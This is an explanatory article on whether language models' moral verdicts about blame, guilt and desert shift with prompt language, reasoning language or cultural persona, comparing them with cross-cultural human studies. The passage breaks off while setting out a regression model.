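# Whether language models carry culture-specific notions of desert, guilt and responsibility

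## What desert, guilt and responsibility mean, and how models are tested on them

People now ask language models moral questions in many languages, such as who was in the wrong, who should apologise and who has earned a reward. Societies differ on these questions, for example on how much intention matters to fault and whether a family shares a member's guilt. Researchers have begun to test whether models' answers differ in the same way when the models are asked in another language or told to answer as someone from another country. The results depend heavily on exactly what the models are asked.

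Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm embezzles clients' money for two years. His parents know nothing about it. His employer lets him both approve and record payments, and nobody checks his work. When the theft is discovered, the clients ask who is responsible. Almost everyone will name the bookkeeper, but people will disagree about his parents and the firm, partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

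### Responsibility, blame and guilt

Causal responsibility means having brought an outcome about, whether or not one is to blame for it. The bookkeeper is causally responsible, and so to some extent is the firm, since requiring a second signature would probably have stopped him. A person can cause harm without being at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but their ignorance counts against blaming them. The same is true of a colleague who processed one of the bookkeeper's transfers in good faith.

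English speakers use "to blame" for causes as well as for moral fault. They say, for example, that a hurricane is "to blame" for a wrecked harbour, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) separates from the blame that people direct at one another. "Responsible" can also mean having a duty. Someone who says that the parents are responsible for paying the clients back may think only that a decent family would do so, without finding the parents at fault.

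Blame means holding someone at fault for a wrong, and a person who merits it is blameworthy. Philosophers dispute whether blaming someone takes more than a judgment. An accomplice can recognise that his partner's crime is wrong and still admire how well the partner carried it out, which suggests that judging someone blameworthy differs from blaming him. Tests of language models measure only the judgment, meaning the position an answer expresses, which they record as a verdict or a number. They don't show whether anything in the model corresponds to resentment.

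Guilt has two meanings that are easy to confuse when translating a question. It can be the fact or verdict of having done wrong, as when a court finds a defendant guilty, or the distress of feeling that one has done wrong. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace groups the emotion with resentment and indignation, as the form such attitudes take when people direct them at themselves. Either kind of guilt can occur without the other. The bookkeeper may be guilty and feel nothing. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan (2021) discuss Bernard Williams's example of the reverse, in which a lorry driver hits a child through no fault of his own and feels guilt, though his degree of blameworthiness is zero.

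The parents could feel guilty in this way. They might also feel shame, which is distress at how one appears as a person, to others or to oneself, rather than at a particular act. A mother who stops going to the market because the neighbours know about her son is ashamed, even if she is certain that she did nothing wrong.

People also explain why the bookkeeper stole, which psychologists call attribution. A dispositional attribution cites his traits (he is greedy), and a situational one cites his circumstances (he had debts, and nobody checked the books). These explanations often influence blame, but two people can agree that he is at fault and still explain his conduct differently.

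### Desert

Desert is the good or bad treatment a person merits because of something they did or are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard analysis as "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is a person, M is a treatment, and B is a fact about the person, which philosophers call the desert base. For example, a bookkeeper deserves a penalty in virtue of having stolen. Napoletano (2022), in *Desert Is a Dyadic Relation*, rejects this three-part form as a metaphysical error. The form is still useful for comparing cultures, because people can agree on the treatment but disagree about the base.

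The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes an employee who works hard, produces a lot, is loyal to his employer and needs more money because of health problems in his family. People may agree that he deserves a raise but disagree about which of these facts is the reason. A test that records only whether he gets the raise will miss that disagreement. Desert also differs from entitlement, which depends on an institution's rules. If a bookkeeper's contract guarantees him a pension whatever he does, he is entitled to it, but most people will think he does not deserve it.

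According to a principle that Joel Feinberg mentioned in 1970, a desert base must be a fact about the person who deserves. The theft is a fact about the son, but being the parents of a thief is a fact about the parents, so this principle doesn't rule out that they deserve something for it. A stricter principle does rule this out, because it requires that people be responsible for having the base. Philosophers have found counterexamples to the stricter principle. For example, diners who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food deserve compensation, though they aren't responsible for their illness. But the best-known counterexamples concern compensation, apology and care, so they don't refute a narrower rule that covers only penalties. Whether people everywhere accept even the narrower rule is an empirical question.

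### Groups and their members

Collective responsibility falls on a group, or on its members because they belong to it. Philosophers disagree about both whether a group can itself be at fault and how its fault spreads to its members, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains. Collins and de Haan hold that a group's blameworthiness doesn't determine its members', or the reverse, so a company can be blameworthy even if no employee is. They treat a company as a possible target of blame when it has a procedure for making decisions and can take moral reasons into account. The bookkeeper's firm plausibly meets these conditions, and a client can blame it for having no checks without also blaming the receptionist. Few families have such a procedure, so saying that "the family" is guilty will often just mean that the relatives are.

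Vicarious responsibility is responsibility for what somebody else did. H. D. Lewis, writing in 1948, called collective responsibility "barbarous" because he thought people could be morally guilty only through conduct that they themselves considered wrong. Collins and de Haan allow more, holding that members of a group answer for one another's contributions to the extent that they share intentions, influence one another and know what the others are doing. The bookkeeper's parents had no part in the plan and didn't know about it, so the only basis for blaming them is their influence in bringing him up, which is a weak basis. People who hold the parents to account anyway may be giving weight to kinship itself. Or they may have in mind what philosophers call forward-looking responsibility, the task of putting harm right, which does not require fault.

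### How developers make a model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but has had little practice as an assistant. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example answers and preferences between answers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and code for every step of one family of models. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens (short chunks of text). Post-training used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. For the larger of the two model sizes, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9.

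Training on human preferences is shorter than pretraining but could matter as much. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses to the same prompt for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. If those reviewers find it obvious that the bookkeeper's parents are blameless, their preferences can push the model toward that judgment, whatever the pretraining text contained. The evaluator pool is the group of people whose judgments supply training preferences or the correct answers in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

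### How researchers test models

Many tests use vignettes, short stories that end in a question. The model gives a rating, say from 1 to 7, or a verdict such as "at fault" or "not at fault". Researchers compare its answers with a human baseline, people's judgments on comparable questions. This baseline depends on which people were asked.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, took 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the person telling the story behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the teller in 53.6% of them, and this rate served as the baseline. The baseline is coarse because a model could match it and still disagree with the forum about hundreds of stories. Li and colleagues added 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese collection and had language models translate each set into the other language. In one story, wealthy parents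 refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she first takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents when the story was in English and supported them when it was in Chinese.

Such a test can vary both the prompt language, in which the case and question are written, and the reasoning language, in which the model has to write out its reasoning. Li and colleagues varied them separately, so a model might read a dilemma in English and reason about it in Chinese. One of their instructions told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". This describes a kind of person as well as a language, so it resembles a persona prompt, which tells a model to answer as a person from a named country or culture. Li and colleagues ran a further experiment to check whether personas explained the effect.

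Researchers often combine persona prompts with questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) used a standard 24-question survey of cultural values and 180 questions from international opinion polls, with human answers from 15 countries. Questionnaires are convenient because human answers are already available, but their questions tend to be about values in general terms. A person's agreement that family is very important doesn't show whether they think the bookkeeper's parents should repay the clients.

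### Three conditions for a culture-specific notion

A model's answers have to meet three conditions before they support the claim that it carries a culture-specific notion of blame, desert or responsibility:

1. Shift: its judgment changes with the language or with another cultural cue, such as a persona prompt.
2. Direction: the change goes towards how people in that society judge.
3. Stability: the pattern holds across wordings, answer formats and tasks.

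A model might assign the bookkeeper's parents no blame in English but some in Japanese. This difference could reflect a culture-specific notion of blame, but it could also have other causes. The model may perform less well in Japanese, or the translator may have chosen a word for "blame" that is closer to "duty". The model may also assign more blame to everyone in Japanese. If its ratings of the bookkeeper and the firm rise as much as its rating of the parents, the change is not specific to family.

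Counting every "yes" as blame can misrecord answers to negative questions. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) point out in *Same Judgment, Different Yes* that the Japanese *hai* ("yes") confirms the negative when it answers a neutral negative question. In reply to "Do his parents not share the blame?", *hai* means that they do not. Huang and colleagues put plain and negative questions to eight models in six languages and scored the replies by a similar fixed rule for yes and no. The opening yes or no indicated a different judgment from the full sentence in about 31% of clear replies to negative questions, compared with 3% of those to plain questions.

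Even when a model's verdict really does change with the language, it can fail to move toward the local judgment. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave 13 models a set of dilemmas that people had judged natively in each of six languages. The models' verdicts varied with the language, but they matched the local majority best in English, scoring 0.75 where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If the models had been picking up local standards along with the language, the Hindi score should have been much closer to the English one.

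Persona prompts also did badly on direction when Khan and colleagues tested them. Even after an automatic method tuned the prompts on human answers, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other.

Khan and colleagues also showed that changing a question's format can shift models' answers even when the change has nothing to do with culture. They tested five models current in early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). In a separate trial, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries above lives in others, but when the researchers added a "no preference" option, it chose that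 option in every comparison. Newer models may be steadier, but researchers have to check each one.

A model's answers can vary somewhat and still count as stable, because the design of a rating scale changes people's answers too. But the difference between languages must persist. If a model really holds the parents more responsible in Japanese, it should still do so when the question uses "fault" instead of "blame", when the thief is a nurse, and when the task is to draft a letter to the clients.

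A model can also give the same verdict in every language and still be culture-bound. Perhaps it clears the parents each time because most of the text and reviewers used to train it came from places where people would do the same. It would then be applying one society's notion everywhere. Researchers can't detect this from the model's answers alone. They also need data on how people in several societies judge the same kind of case.

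## How human judgments of blame and desert differ between societies

Anthropologists and psychologists compare societies' views of blame and desert by telling people in each one the same story and asking how bad the act was, who was responsible or who should bear the consequences. People in different societies judge differently, but many of the differences are modest, and some appear only for certain offences.

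### Intentions and accidents

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale communities that live by foraging, herding or gardening, among them the Himba of Namibia and the Yasawa Islanders of Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. Each person heard four stories, about a man who hits someone, takes another person's bag, poisons a well or eats a forbidden food. In some versions he acted on purpose and in others by accident. Other versions didn't state his intention but gave him a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. People then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment he should get and what others would think of him.

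Across the ten societies, the odds of a rating one step harsher were about 5 times higher when a person acted on purpose or with a motive. They were 20 times higher for theft and 7 times higher for the poisoned well, but only 1.5 times higher for the food taboo. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Barrett and colleagues found no significant overall effect among the Himba and the Yasawa Islanders. For theft and poisoning, the two most harmful acts studied, intention made little or no difference in these two societies or among the Hadza, who are hunter-gatherers in Tanzania.

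A second set of stories, all about a man striking someone, tested excuses. People in nearly every society largely excused him if he was defending himself, or if he had to get past the other man to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Without one of these two excuses, the odds of a harsher rating were 25 times as high. Societies differed more on honest mistakes. In one story, the man thinks he is breaking up a fight, but the fighters are only playing. This mistake largely excused him in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but not at all in Yasawa. The same was true of mental illness. A sincere belief that hitting weak people toughens them up did not excuse him in any society.

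A model that imitated Yasawa Islanders by ignoring a person's reasons for acting would judge self-defence differently from the way they do. To imitate them accurately, it would have to accept some excuses and reject others.

Later work in Fiji confirmed the original finding but complicated it. In *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019) compared indigenous Yasawa Islanders with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans. The Yasawans gave more weight to outcomes than the other two groups did, and they judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. But when the researchers first prompted them to think about people's thoughts, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. The Yasawans evidently can weigh intentions, and the difference may lie in whether they do so unprompted. The human baseline is therefore sensitive to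 wording, since a questionnaire that draws attention to a person's thoughts could produce a different "Yasawan view" from one that doesn't.

Barrett has since argued against ranking societies by how much they care about intentions. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, note that in the 2016 data the weight of intention varied about as much between offences as between societies. Differences in how severely particular societies judged particular offences were more than twice as large as either. They also cite cases where the same people consider intention for some offences but not others. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe such a case in Madagascar. People there hold that incest brings catastrophe whether or not the couple knew they were related, and the whole community has to repair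 the damage. But if someone kills a neighbour's chicken, the same people ask whether it was an accident. An apology and restitution are enough for an accident, while a deliberate killing leads to a village assembly and punitive damages.

Americans also largely disregard intentions when judging someone who broke a speed limit, and American students judge a truck driver's accident more strictly if he was driving for a business. Barrett and Saxe suggest that some apparent disagreements about intention are really about care. People who depend on scarce water may think that putting any substance in a well is reckless, so a man who poisons it by accident was negligent. They might agree with Californians that a reasonable mistake is an excuse but think this one was unreasonable. The 2016 stories can't fully separate disagreement about intention from disagreement about care, and a test of a model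 would need to include a question about negligence to do so.

The weak effect of intention on judgments of the food taboo may not extend to purity offences in general. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review newer experiments in which every story gave equally clear information about intention. In these experiments, intention counted as much for disgusting acts as for harmful ones, including in Iran, where purity is an important moral value.

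The second comes from a much larger sample of 27,502 people in 45 countries. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) reports how they judged cases in which someone saves several people but causes one death. Intention and physical force affected people's judgments in much the same way across the samples. Intention here means that the death was a means of saving the others rather than a foreseen side effect, so the study doesn't show whether people everywhere excuse accidents to the same degree. It also asked whether the action was moral, not how much to blame the person who did it.

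Even within one country, people's judgments can depend on which question they are asked. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people mostly judge how wrong an act was by what the person wanted and believed, but give more weight to the actual harm when they assign blame or punishment. Barrett and colleagues found instead that their three ratings (badness, punishment and reputation) rose and fell together. Researchers who compare a model's blame ratings with human ratings of wrongness could therefore mistake a difference between questions for a difference between cultures.

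### Explanations of a crime and its punishment

Several studies found that people in East and South Asia were as harsh as Americans, or harsher, in punishing crime. This was puzzling because they cite circumstances more often than Americans do when they explain conduct, and people who attribute a crime to circumstances usually punish it less.

Park, Vepachedu and colleagues (2025), in *Not That Important Why You Did It*, proposed that the explanation itself counts for less in some cultures. They asked people to judge an offender and then say how far his conduct came from his character or his situation, and measured how strongly the two answers were correlated. In the punishment studies, participants read about 12 crimes and chose a sentence on an 11-step scale, from no punishment to life in prison without parole.

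| Judgment | European Americans: change per point towards "character" | Asian Americans: change per point towards "character" | Participants (European / Asian American) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 0.38 | 0.23 | 91 / 76 |
| Punishment, first study | 0.20 | 0.14 | 158 / 106 |
| Punishment, second study | 0.27 | 0.13 | 92 / 229 |
| Likelihood of reoffending, first study | 0.30 | 0.26 | 158 / 106 |
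| Likelihood of reoffending, second study | 0.34 | 0.30 | 92 / 229 |
| Likelihood of rejoining the community after punishment | −0.24 | −0.18 | 61 / 174 |

In the second punishment study, an explanation of the crime that leaned three points further towards character was associated with a sentence about 0.8 of a step harsher among European Americans and 0.4 of a step harsher among Asian Americans. The Asian Americans thus gave the cause of the crime about half as much weight. A separate online study of 223 people found a similar contrast between people who described themselves as more independent and those who said they were more bound to their groups.

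The results are less consistent in the details. In the second punishment study, the gap was large for severe crimes (0.61 against 0.31) and absent for mild ones. For support for rehabilitation, the same study found a gap only for mild crimes. When Park and colleagues asked how likely offenders were to reoffend after serving the sentence and completing the programmes, the two groups no longer differed in how much they relied on the cause.

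All participants were recruited in the United States, many from one Texas university, so the study provides little direct evidence about people in Seoul or Delhi. Participants also gave their explanations after choosing the punishment, and some may have adjusted their explanations to fit it. In that case, the table partly measures people's preference for consistent answers.

Differences in overall harshness were small. Asian Americans chose sentences about a quarter of a step longer on average, whereas sentences for severe crimes were at least three steps longer than those for mild crimes. A model that became much harsher when told to answer as an Asian American would overstate the difference. A more informative test is whether the prompt weakens the link between the model's explanations and its verdicts.

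### A grandfather's wrongs

Lee and Holyoak (2022), in *Familial Guilt*, tested whether people think responsibility passes down through a family. They gave 649 Americans and 641 South Koreans a story in which a factory owner exploits a poor family, and two of its youngest members die while working for him. Decades later, his grandson, a middle-aged lawyer, wins the lottery and sets aside $10,000 for charity. Participants divided the money between educating the victims' descendants, who are still needy, and a fund for hungry children abroad. They also rated from 1 to 5 how responsible the grandson should feel. The Korean version moved the story from New York to Seoul and gave the characters Korean names.

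Koreans gave the descendants $6,996 on average, and Americans gave $5,647. Koreans averaged 2.90 on responsibility and Americans averaged 2.03, though only 285 of the Americans answered that question because the researchers added it partway through. The difference in money was about half a standard deviation. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Korean would give more than a randomly chosen American about 64% of the time.

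Lee and Holyoak also varied the family tie. The factory owner was the lawyer's biological grandfather, his grandfather by adoption, his grandmother's second husband or no relation. People in both countries gave more when the tie was by blood ($6,875) than when there was none ($5,859). They also gave more if the lawyer had benefited from the factory owner's money. Lee and Holyoak had expected Koreans to be more sensitive to the family tie, but the tie did not have a larger effect on Koreans' donations. Koreans gave more in every version, even when the lawyer was unrelated to the factory owner and had received nothing from him.

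The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for a special Korean idea of family guilt than its title suggests. It shows that Koreans expected more restitution from everyone in the story's central role. Some of the difference in donations might also come from attitudes to foreign charities, since money withheld from the descendants went abroad. The responsibility ratings avoid that problem, but they measured how responsible participants thought the lawyer *should feel*. As Lee and Holyoak acknowledge, people can want him to feel responsible without holding him responsible.

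To match these results, a model would have to assign the bookkeeper's parents more responsibility in Korean than in English. Its judgments would also have to depend on the closeness of the tie and on any benefit the parents received, and each factor would need to have about the same effect in both languages.

Older ethnographies give stronger examples of families sharing guilt. *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) quotes an account of the Nivkh of eastern Siberia, whose clans avenged every killing, intentional or not, on the killer or another male of his clan. According to Barrett and Saxe, Curtin and colleagues found signs of collective guilt in 45 of the 71 societies they could classify, and in 16 of 38 they found at least one rule that imposed the same penalty whether or not a harm was intended. But such rules usually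 covered homicide, and Barrett and Saxe object to labelling a whole society by them. The Igbo of Nigeria, for example, are classified as intermediate although they distinguish murder from manslaughter. The ethnographies also describe past customs, which may be a poor guide to how these peoples' descendants judge today.

### Leaders and organisations

In 1985 a Japan Air Lines jet crashed, killing more than 500 people. A major newspaper immediately called the chief executive's resignation unavoidable, and he soon resigned, although nobody yet knew the cause. Zemba, Young and Morris (2006), in *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*, asked whether Japanese people would blame a leader who could not have caused the harm. They expected people to blame the organisation first and then its current head as its stand-in.

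In one study, 60 Japanese and 56 American students read about a schoolgirl who got food poisoning because the school cook forgot to refrigerate some eggs. In the key version, the principal had taken the job after the incident. On a scale from 1 to 4, the Japanese students rated the new principal's responsibility at 2.16 and the Americans at 1.29. The Japanese students also held the school more responsible (3.84 against 2.94), which accounted for part of the difference in how the two groups rated the principal. Students in both countries rated the cook's responsibility near the maximum.

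A score of 2 meant "not much", so the average Japanese student gave the new principal a little responsibility and the average American gave almost none. If the bookkeeper's firm appointed a new director after the theft was discovered, a model that followed the Japanese pattern would blame the new director a little without blaming the bookkeeper any less.

Zemba and colleagues surveyed 325 adults in a city near Tokyo to test whether people who hold a new leader responsible are assigning blame or only expecting the leader to put things right. The survey used a story about a delivery driver who speeds and injures someone. People who held the driver's new supervisor responsible tended to want an apology and a financial penalty from the supervisor. Once the researchers controlled for those two demands, responsibility had almost no connection with wanting better safety training or monitoring, so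 respondents seem to have meant something close to blame. They held the new supervisor less responsible (about 1.5, against 2.06) if the driver had been off duty.

In a third study's scenario, two factories released wastes that were harmless separately but unforeseeably became toxic when they mixed. When the two companies had merged only after the release, 27 Japanese students rated the executives' responsibility at 8.41 out of 10, compared with 4.96 among 27 Americans. The gap was only one point when the factories had always belonged to one company, or still belonged to two. This supports the idea that the Japanese students were responding to the leaders' current position. However, most of the overall gap between the countries remained after Zemba and colleagues allowed for how much people blamed the companies, so the explanation that leaders stand in for their companies is incomplete.

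Zemba and colleagues found that Asian Americans' judgments were closer to the Japanese pattern than European Americans' were. They took this as a sign that the cause is psychological and not just a difference in company law. However, the comparison used groups of 25 and 32 people, split across three versions of the story, which is too few to be conclusive.

Japanese and American students also both held a principal more responsible if he had been running the school when the eggs went bad. Hamilton and Sanders had earlier found that people in both countries judge a person by what he did and by what his role required. A test of a model therefore needs at least two leaders, one who was in charge at the time and one who wasn't, to distinguish these ordinary judgments about duty from blame by proxy.

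### Rewards for merit and luck

Societies also differ over whether someone who contributes more deserves a larger reward. In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015), children from three societies divided the proceeds of a joint task to which they had contributed unequally. German children divided them in proportion to what each child had produced. Children from a herding society in Kenya, where authority rests with elders, took no account of contribution. Children from a partly hunter-gatherer community in Namibia shared more equally than either other group and gave contribution a limited role.

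Adults in two rich Western countries also disagree about how much inequality is fair. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) asked Americans and Norwegians to decide whether to redistribute real earnings between two workers, one of whom had earned more through either luck or higher productivity. People in both countries accepted more inequality when it came from productivity, but Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians did. The two groups differed in what they thought was fair, but gave similar importance to how much money redistribution would waste.

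The design is useful for testing models because it changes the source of the workers' pay but not the amount. A model that lets workers keep more when told to answer as an American has captured only the difference in level between the countries. To capture what the countries share, it must also treat pay from luck differently from pay from productivity when told to answer as a Norwegian.

Rules for sharing also change with the setting. Barrett and Saxe suggest that the equal sharing anthropologists report among hunter-gatherers may not be so different from sharing within American households. A manager who pays her sales staff by results probably doesn't divide food among her family by the same rule. A study of children's games or strangers' wages therefore covers only part of a society's ideas about desert.

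### Why "individualist West, collectivist East" predicts poorly

Researchers often explain such findings by saying that Westerners think of people as individuals and East Asians think of them as members of groups. This explanation fits some results, including the Japanese students' views of the new principal, but it predicts judgments poorly, partly because it groups together people who disagree. It classes both Norway and the United States as individualist, for example. Indigenous Yasawans and Fijians of Indian descent live in the same country, yet they weigh accidents differently.

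Direct measurements of collectivism also haven't explained the gaps. In a preliminary study of 361 people, Lee and Holyoak found no significant relation between scores on a collectivism scale and judgments of collective responsibility. For the main experiment, they measured how strongly people identified with their own families. Koreans scored slightly higher than Americans (5.21 against 4.95 out of 7), but family identification didn't account for the difference in either donations or responsibility ratings.

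*Morality of Mentality and Culture* (2025), a replication and extension of earlier research on religion, found that Americans generally condemned immoral thoughts less than members of the same religion in other countries did. One might expect the opposite if Westerners cared more about what goes on in people's minds in every respect.

Curtin and colleagues explain the differences more specifically, by how far kinship organises people's lives. Where relatives largely determine whom one marries, lives with and defends, people may gain less from working out each person's motives, and arguing about them could damage relationships that nobody can leave. Using the 2016 stories, they found that people in societies with stronger kinship institutions gave less weight to intentions. Unlike an East–West division, this explanation can also distinguish one small-scale society from another. But it rests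 on only ten societies, so it is hard to separate kinship from other things that vary alongside it, such as schooling, wealth and experience of courts.

Any label for a whole society also leaves out the disagreement within it. For the stories about excuses in Barrett and colleagues' study, differences between individuals were about four times as large as overall differences between societies (variances of 1.6 and 0.37 in their statistical model). For the stories about intention, differences between individuals were slightly smaller than those between societies (0.81 and 1.05). Some of the disagreement within a society follows group lines. Kupfer and colleagues describe an American study in which strong partisans gave less weight to an excuse when the wrongdoer belonged to the other party.

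Variation within a society affects what counts as success for a model. A model that gave the descendants in Lee and Holyoak's story $6,996 every time someone asked in Korean would match the Korean average exactly, but it would misrepresent Koreans, whose answers ranged from nothing to the full $10,000.

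## Whether a model's verdict of fault changes with the language

Language models often give different verdicts of fault in different languages. There is little evidence that these changes bring the verdicts closer to the judgments of people who speak those languages.

Early tests used general questionnaires. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, gave ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the Defining Issues Test, a psychological test of moral reasoning, in Chinese, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, a questionnaire about moral values in eight languages. The models' apparent values varied with the language. Later researchers asked models to judge particular people and acts.

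### Separating the story's language from the reasoning's

In the paternity-test dilemma, the son has been dating his girlfriend for only six months, and she is a recovering addict. One model's verdict condemned his parents in English and supported them in Chinese. Perhaps the Chinese wording changed how the model represented the people involved. Or perhaps reasoning in Chinese led it to produce arguments that are more common in Chinese text. A test that changes the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning together can't distinguish these explanations.

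Li and colleagues therefore used all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. In the case they use to illustrate the method, the verdict follows the reasoning language, whichever language the story is in. The English reasoning in that case stresses equality and the Chinese reasoning stresses loyalty.

The study tested 13 models from 2025. Nine completed all four versions, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5. The other four took only the all-English and all-Chinese versions. Two of those four, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, didn't reason in Chinese even when told to.

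The Chinese dilemmas came from CMoralEval, a multiple-choice benchmark. Li and colleagues rewrote its questions as first-person stories in the style of the Reddit forum. In one, the administrator of a discussion site deletes every thread about a controversial public figure and asks whether that was wrong. The Reddit dilemmas are mostly about families, while the Chinese ones are mostly about workplaces and other institutions. A difference in verdicts between the two sets could come from their topics, so comparing versions of the same story is more informative.

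Let B(s, r) be a model's blame rate, meaning the percentage of stories in which it finds the teller at fault, when the story is in language s and the reasoning is in language r. With E for English and C for Chinese, the two effects are:

$$\text{Prompt-language effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|B(C,E)-B(E,E)| + |B(C,C)-B(E,C)|\big)$$

$$\text{Reasoning-language effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|B(E,C)-B(E,E)| + |B(C,C)-B(C,E)|\big)$$

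Each formula changes one language, holds the other fixed and averages the two resulting differences. Here is an example with invented blame rates:

| Invented rates | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 50% | 42% |
| Story in Chinese | 48% | 36% |

Switching the story from English to Chinese lowers the rate by 2 percentage points when the model reasons in English (50% to 48%) and by 6 when it reasons in Chinese (42% to 36%), so the average prompt-language effect is 4 points. Switching the reasoning from English to Chinese lowers the rate by 8 points for English stories (50% to 42%) and by 12 for Chinese ones (48% to 36%), so the average reasoning-language effect is 10 points.

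The vertical bars in the formulas remove the sign of each difference. If the Chinese story had raised the rate from 50% to 52% instead of lowering it to 48%, the prompt-language effect would still be 4 points. The formulas therefore measure how much a model's severity changes, not whether the model becomes harsher or more lenient.

### How much the verdicts changed

Changing the reasoning language moved the blame rate about twice as much as changing the prompt language. But individual verdicts can change without moving the blame rate, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Li and colleagues also counted these reversals, and by that measure the two changes of language had similar effects. The table gives averages for the nine models that completed all four versions.

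| What changed | Blame rate, Reddit dilemmas | Blame rate, Chinese dilemmas | Verdicts reversed, Reddit dilemmas | Verdicts reversed, Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning language | 7.2 points | 6.9 points | 18% | 13% |
| Prompt language | 3.5 points | 3.3 points | 18% | 16% |

The two measures differ because changing the reasoning language mostly shifted verdicts in one direction. Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of verdicts from eight models, changing only the reasoning language within each pair. The verdict changed in 19% of the pairs, and in 68% of those, switching the reasoning to Chinese cleared a teller the model had otherwise blamed. Changing the story's language made some models harsher and others more lenient.

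The effect varied widely between models. Changing the reasoning language moved Ernie's blame rate by more than 20 points. Neither change moved Claude Sonnet 4's blame rate by as much as 3 points, but each reversed about 13% of its verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas. An auditor who looked only at the blame rate would wrongly conclude that language hardly affected this model's verdicts.

Switching both languages at once reversed about 22% of verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas, not much more than switching either one alone. Many of the reversals were probably in close cases, where any small change could reverse the verdict, including a rewording in English.

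The two-to-one ratio depends partly on three models that often did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Ernie followed it for 37% of the Reddit dilemmas and for none of the Chinese ones. Among the six models that followed it more than 90% of the time, the reasoning language changed the blame rate by 5.2 points and the prompt language by 3.5, a ratio of about 1.5 to one.

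### Why Chinese reasoning might be more lenient

The models blamed the narrator less often when everything was in Chinese than when everything was in English, with an average drop of about 5.6 points on the Reddit dilemmas.

Part of this may come from the translation. Li and colleagues told the translating model to write natural, colloquial Chinese and to adapt the culture where appropriate, and it changed some details of the stories. In one original, someone had been watching YouTube clips about a meat smoker and texted a picture of it. In the Chinese version, that person used the Chinese app Xiaohongshu and sent a link on WeChat. A reader of the Chinese version would reasonably assume that these people live in China. A model that judged them by Chinese customs would then be responding to a change in the facts as well as in the language.

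When Li and colleagues repeated the test with Google Translate, the average fall shrank to 2.6 points. The difference between the two translations could be due to chance, so the fall may not really have halved. The reasoning language still had a larger effect than the prompt language, at 7.8 points against 3.4.

To check whether the models were merely playing a Chinese persona, Li and colleagues gave three of them 30 stories and told them to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. With that instruction, the share of cases in which Ernie's Chinese and English verdicts differed fell from 50% to 37%. The share fell from 29% to 25% for Qwen3, and from 12% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4, a difference of about one story. The instruction removed only part of the effect, so role-play is probably not the whole explanation. But 30 stories are too few to measure how much it explains,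 and a model may not follow the instruction.

A simpler possibility is that the models deliberated less in Chinese. Their reasoning had about a quarter as many characters in Chinese as in English, though the real difference is smaller because Chinese needs fewer characters to express the same content. Lenient verdicts also tended to come with shorter reasoning. A model that stops early may accept the teller's account before considering the other side. Li and colleagues did not compare reasoning of equal length, so they can't rule this out.

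### Different priorities or a different level of severity

A culture-specific notion of blame should affect which facts count against a person. A model could instead count the same facts in both languages but require more of them in Chinese before it blames anyone.

To distinguish these, Li and colleagues had five language models rate how prominent six moral considerations were in each teller's account: harm, equality, proportionality (people getting what their contribution merits), loyalty, authority and purity. They then fitted an equation that predicts each model's verdicts from the ratings:

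$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d x_d$$

P is the probability that the model blames the teller, and x_d is the rating for consideration d. The coefficient β_d measures how much that consideration raises or lowers blame. The constant β_0 is the model's severity when no consideration is prominent.

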